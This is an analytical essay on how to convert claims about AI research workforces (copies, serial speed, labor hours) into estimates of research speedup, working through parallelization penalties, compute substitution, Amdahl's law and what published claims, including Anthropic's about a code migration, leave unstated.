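Suppose an AI company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally skilled AI copies that work 30 times as fast. The scenario comes from Forethought's interviews, where the company also got extra chips for the copies. Here it has to run everything on the chips it already owns.

| Unit | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Copies | 30 times | 30 for each researcher |
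| Serial speed multiple | 30 times | Speed of each copy |
| Human-labor-hour equivalents | 900 times | 30 × 30 |
| FLOP/s | 1 times | Same chips |
| Task time horizon | No multiple | Same skill |

Working faster doesn't change the time horizon, because a copy that finishes a 30-hour job in one hour has still done a 30-hour job, and the researcher could have done that job too.

The figure of 900 holds only if the copies work the same number of hours a day as the researchers did. If the copies run around the clock and the researchers worked eight-hour days, labor hours rise 2,700-fold.

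The FLOP/s stays the same, but running the copies takes some of the computing power that was available for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues treat computing power for experiments, for running AIs and for training as separate inputs. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* assumes that a fifth of an H100 can run one AI researcher at human speed, so the work of 900 people takes 180 H100s. The ordinary AI company in the same post has 2,500 H100s per researcher, so the copies would use about 7% of its chips, which is small enough to ignore at first.

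### From labor to research progress

A forecaster has to add assumptions to convert 900 times the labor into a rate of progress. The calculations below use illustrative values, with the parallelization penalty (λ) at 0.4, equal weight on labor and computing power, and three values for how easily labor can replace computing power (σ).

| Assumption | Arithmetic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Every hour of labor counts in full | 30 × 30 | 900 |
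| Extra copies get in each other's way, but speed carries no penalty | 30 × 30<sup>0.4</sup> = 30 × 3.9 | 117 |
| Computing power for experiments stays fixed, σ = 1 | 117<sup>0.5</sup> | 11 |
| The same, but σ = 0.8 | (0.5 + 0.5 × 117<sup>−0.25</sup>)<sup>−4</sup> | 5.5 |
| The same, but σ = 0.5 | (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 117)<sup>−1</sup> | 2.0 |

The last three rows are alternatives, and each starts from the 117. They measure how much faster software research goes than before.

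A forecaster who applies the penalty to total labor instead of to the number of copies gets 900<sup>0.4</sup>, or 15, in place of 117. The next table carries all three labor figures through to research progress and adds a σ of 2, at which labor replaces chips easily:

| Labor | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 (no penalty) | 240 | 30 | 8.2 | 2.0 |
| 117 (penalty on copies) | 35 | 11 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
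| 15 (penalty on copies and speed) | 6.0 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 1.9 |

So the same workforce could make research between 1.9 and 240 times as fast. Forethought's estimate of about a 15-fold speedup from 30 copies at 30 times human speed falls between the first two rows of the σ = 1 column because it uses a milder λ of 0.6.

Amdahl's law instead gives a speedup of 4.4 times if 20% of the calendar time can't be shortened and the copies do the rest 30 times faster, since the work then takes 0.2 + 0.8/30 = 0.227 of its original time. A forecaster shouldn't use this to reduce the 5.5 further. If the fixed 20% is time spent waiting for experiments, the σ calculation already includes the shortage of computing power that causes the wait.

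### Which assumption matters most

The next table starts from the 5.5, which uses a λ of 0.4 on copies only and a σ of 0.8, and changes one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Values tried | Research progress |
|---|---|---|
| How easily labor replaces computing power (σ) | 0.5 to 2 | 2.0 to 35 |
| Weight on computing power | 0.59 to 0.45 | 3.8 to 6.9 |
| Parallelization penalty (λ) | 0.2 to 1 | 4.7 to 8.2 |
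| Whether the penalty also applies to speed | Yes or no | 3.1 or 5.5 |
| Share of experiment chips that the copies use | A fifth to none | 4.7 to 5.5 |
| Hours the copies work per day | 8 to 24 | 5.5 to 7.0 |

σ matters far more than anything else. Even moving it from 0.8 to 1 doubles the result, which is more than any other row can do across its whole range.

The value of σ also determines how much the other assumptions matter. When σ is 0.5, the three ways of counting labor give nearly the same answer, so two forecasters would make nearly the same forecast even if one valued the workforce at 15 times the old one and the other at 900 times. When σ is 2, their forecasts differ by a factor of 40.

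σ is also one of the hardest parameters to measure. The two main estimates in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* come from the same companies and years. With labor at 117, research becomes 41 times as fast if σ is 2.58 but doesn't speed up at all if σ is zero. In September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* still called the evidence on computing bottlenecks mixed.

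The interviews also leave open whether there is a ceiling. With labor at 117, the researchers' range of 2 to 20 times faster progress corresponds to a σ between 0.5 and about 1.3, which implies a hard ceiling at the low end and none at the high end. When Forethought asked how much the copies could gain by dividing staff and chips better among projects, one researcher expected a whole project to go 5% faster and another expected a gain of 10 to 100 times.

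More evidence about λ comes from much smaller groups. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one model to work as an organization, in which a chief executive hires up to eight specialists and they coordinate on a message board. Across 12 benchmarks, the organizations scored about as well as a single agent that wrote the same number of tokens, and their estimated time was about a third as long. If nine agents do what one could do at three times the speed, λ is about 0.5, since 9<sup>0.5</sup> = 3. Using 0.5 instead of 0.4 would raise the 5.5 only to 6.0.

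Training seems to matter a lot for teamwork of this kind. When Zarov and colleagues put two other models into the same organization without that training, each model's scores fell on 12 of 16 benchmarks. Even the trained organizations gained nothing on coding benchmarks.

*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compares four agents working separately with one working alone. The four agents did better on three of the four tasks, including a 21% higher score on a programming contest problem. They did no better than the single agent on the task closest to AI research, which used nanochat, a small language model project.

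All these teams are far smaller than a company of 1,000 researchers that gains 30,000 copies. If Trammell's ceiling on useful researchers limited the company to 5,000 copies, labor would be worth 30 × 5<sup>0.4</sup>, or 57, instead of 117, and research would go 4.6 times as fast instead of 5.5. The loss is small because the 5,000 copies still work at 30 times human speed and scarce chips already limited what the other 25,000 could add.

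### Fewer, smarter copies

The 30 copies are no better at research than the people they replace. Greenblatt suggests in a footnote to *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* that a company that can run a huge number of researchers as good as the best humans might also be able to run a smaller number who are far better than any human.

Suppose the company switches to a model that needs ten times as much compute per token. It now runs three copies for each original researcher instead of 30, still at 30 times human speed. These copies choose and interpret experiments so well that they learn 2.3 times as much from the same chips. The 2.3 is only an example, taken from Jaffe and Sherburn's figure for Claude Opus 5.5 against the best human experts.

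| | 30 copies of equal skill | 3 smarter copies |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s | 1 | 1 |
| Serial speed multiple | 30 | 30 |
| Copies × speed | 900 | 90 |
| Task time horizon | The researcher's | Probably longer |
| Learned per unit of experiment computing | 1 | 2.3 |
| Research progress, σ = 1 | 10.8 | 10.3 |
| Research progress, σ = 0.8 | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| Research progress, σ = 0.5 | 2.0 | 4.4 |

FLOP/s and speed are the same after the change. Copies times speed falls by nine-tenths, even though research goes faster in two of the three cases. Only the time horizon and the measure of research skill reflect the improvement, and a horizon based on coding tasks might not.

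Labor hours could reflect the change if someone estimated how long a person would take to produce the finished work. A person might need 200 hours to reach a result that a smarter copy reaches in one. But there may be no human time to compare with, as with the Navier–Stokes proof.

The formula shows how much better the copies have to be to justify the switch. The smaller workforce is worth 30 × 3<sup>0.4</sup>, or 47 times the original labor. To match the larger workforce, it has to learn 2.5 times as much from each experiment when σ is 1, 1.4 times as much when σ is 0.8, and only about 1% more when σ is 0.5. The case for fewer, smarter copies is therefore stronger when it is harder to replace chips with labor.

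Treating research skill as extra chips probably understates its value. The 2.3 figure measures time saved on a single chip. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a longer run gives a researcher more rounds of learning from results, while a bigger cluster only allows more experiments in each round.

A stronger objection to counting copies comes from Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Tadepalli finds it implausible that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and so splits research into tasks, of which AI can do only a share. However many copies the company runs, people still have to do the rest. The most that research effort can grow is

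(1 ÷ share of tasks AI can't do)<sup>1/(1−σ)</sup>.

This σ measures how easily one research task can make up for another, not how easily labor can replace chips. Tadepalli uses 0.61. At that value, unlimited copies raise research effort at most 5.9-fold if AI can do half the tasks, and at most 62-fold if it can do 80% of them. The original case avoids this limit only because it assumes the copies can do everything the researchers did. One of Forethought's interviewees thought that assumption highly unlikely, and expected real AIs to be much better than people at some things and worse at others.

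But smarter copies can't make up for a shortage of labor indefinitely. In the same model, an AI that can do more tasks spreads a fixed stock of chips more thinly. Tadepalli finds that a software intelligence explosion requires both the share of tasks AI can do and the work done per chip to grow quickly enough. This happened in 49% of simulations, and work per chip was the tighter limit in 80% of them. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it can't show whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop an explosion.

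### What a claim has to state

Someone who wants to convert a claim about an AI workforce into another unit needs seven pieces of information:

- The number of copies running at once. "900 times the labor" could mean 30 copies at 30 times human speed or 900 copies at human speed. With a λ of 0.4 on copies, the first is worth 117 and the second 15.
- The speed of one copy at finishing a piece of work, kept separate from the number of copies.
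- The quality of the work, including which tasks the AI can't do and how often it fails. Three smarter copies can be worth more than 30 ordinary ones.
- The hours the copies run and the hours a person would have worked. *AIRA_2* (2026), which tests AI research agents, models performance with separate terms for the number of agents and the time they run, each with diminishing returns. A total of agent-hours isn't enough to use a formula like that.
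- The computing power left for experiments after the copies have taken their share.
- The human baseline, including how well that person knows the project.
- Whether the result is labor or progress, and progress in what. If a third of AI progress used to come from larger training runs and those stop growing, software research at 5.5 times its old pace makes AI progress only 3.7 times as fast. The labor figure for the same company is 900.

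Published claims rarely include all of this. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that a tester used the model to move 680,000 lines of code in under a day, and that an engineering team would have needed weeks. That could mean two engineers working for two weeks (160 hours) or ten working for eight weeks (3,200 hours), so the amount of labor is uncertain by a factor of at least 20. The claim also omits how many copies ran and how much time people spent checking the result.

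Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model makes a much more careful claim, that internal measures don't show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development. This is clearly about progress caused by AI, though a reader still needs to know which earlier pace Anthropic is comparing with. Both claims can be true, because a company can save weeks on one migration without doubling the pace at which its models improve.

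The claim about the migration could be rewritten as follows. Only the number of lines and the one-day limit come from Anthropic, and the other details are made up to show what is missing:

Four copies of Claude Opus 5.5 moved 680,000 lines of code in 20 hours. Five engineers who maintain the program would have needed three 40-hour weeks, or 600 hours in total, so each copy worked about 7.5 times as fast as an engineer. The new code passed all the existing tests, and an engineer spent ten hours directing and checking the work. The job needed no experiments, and the 600 hours measure labor saved on one project rather than faster AI progress.
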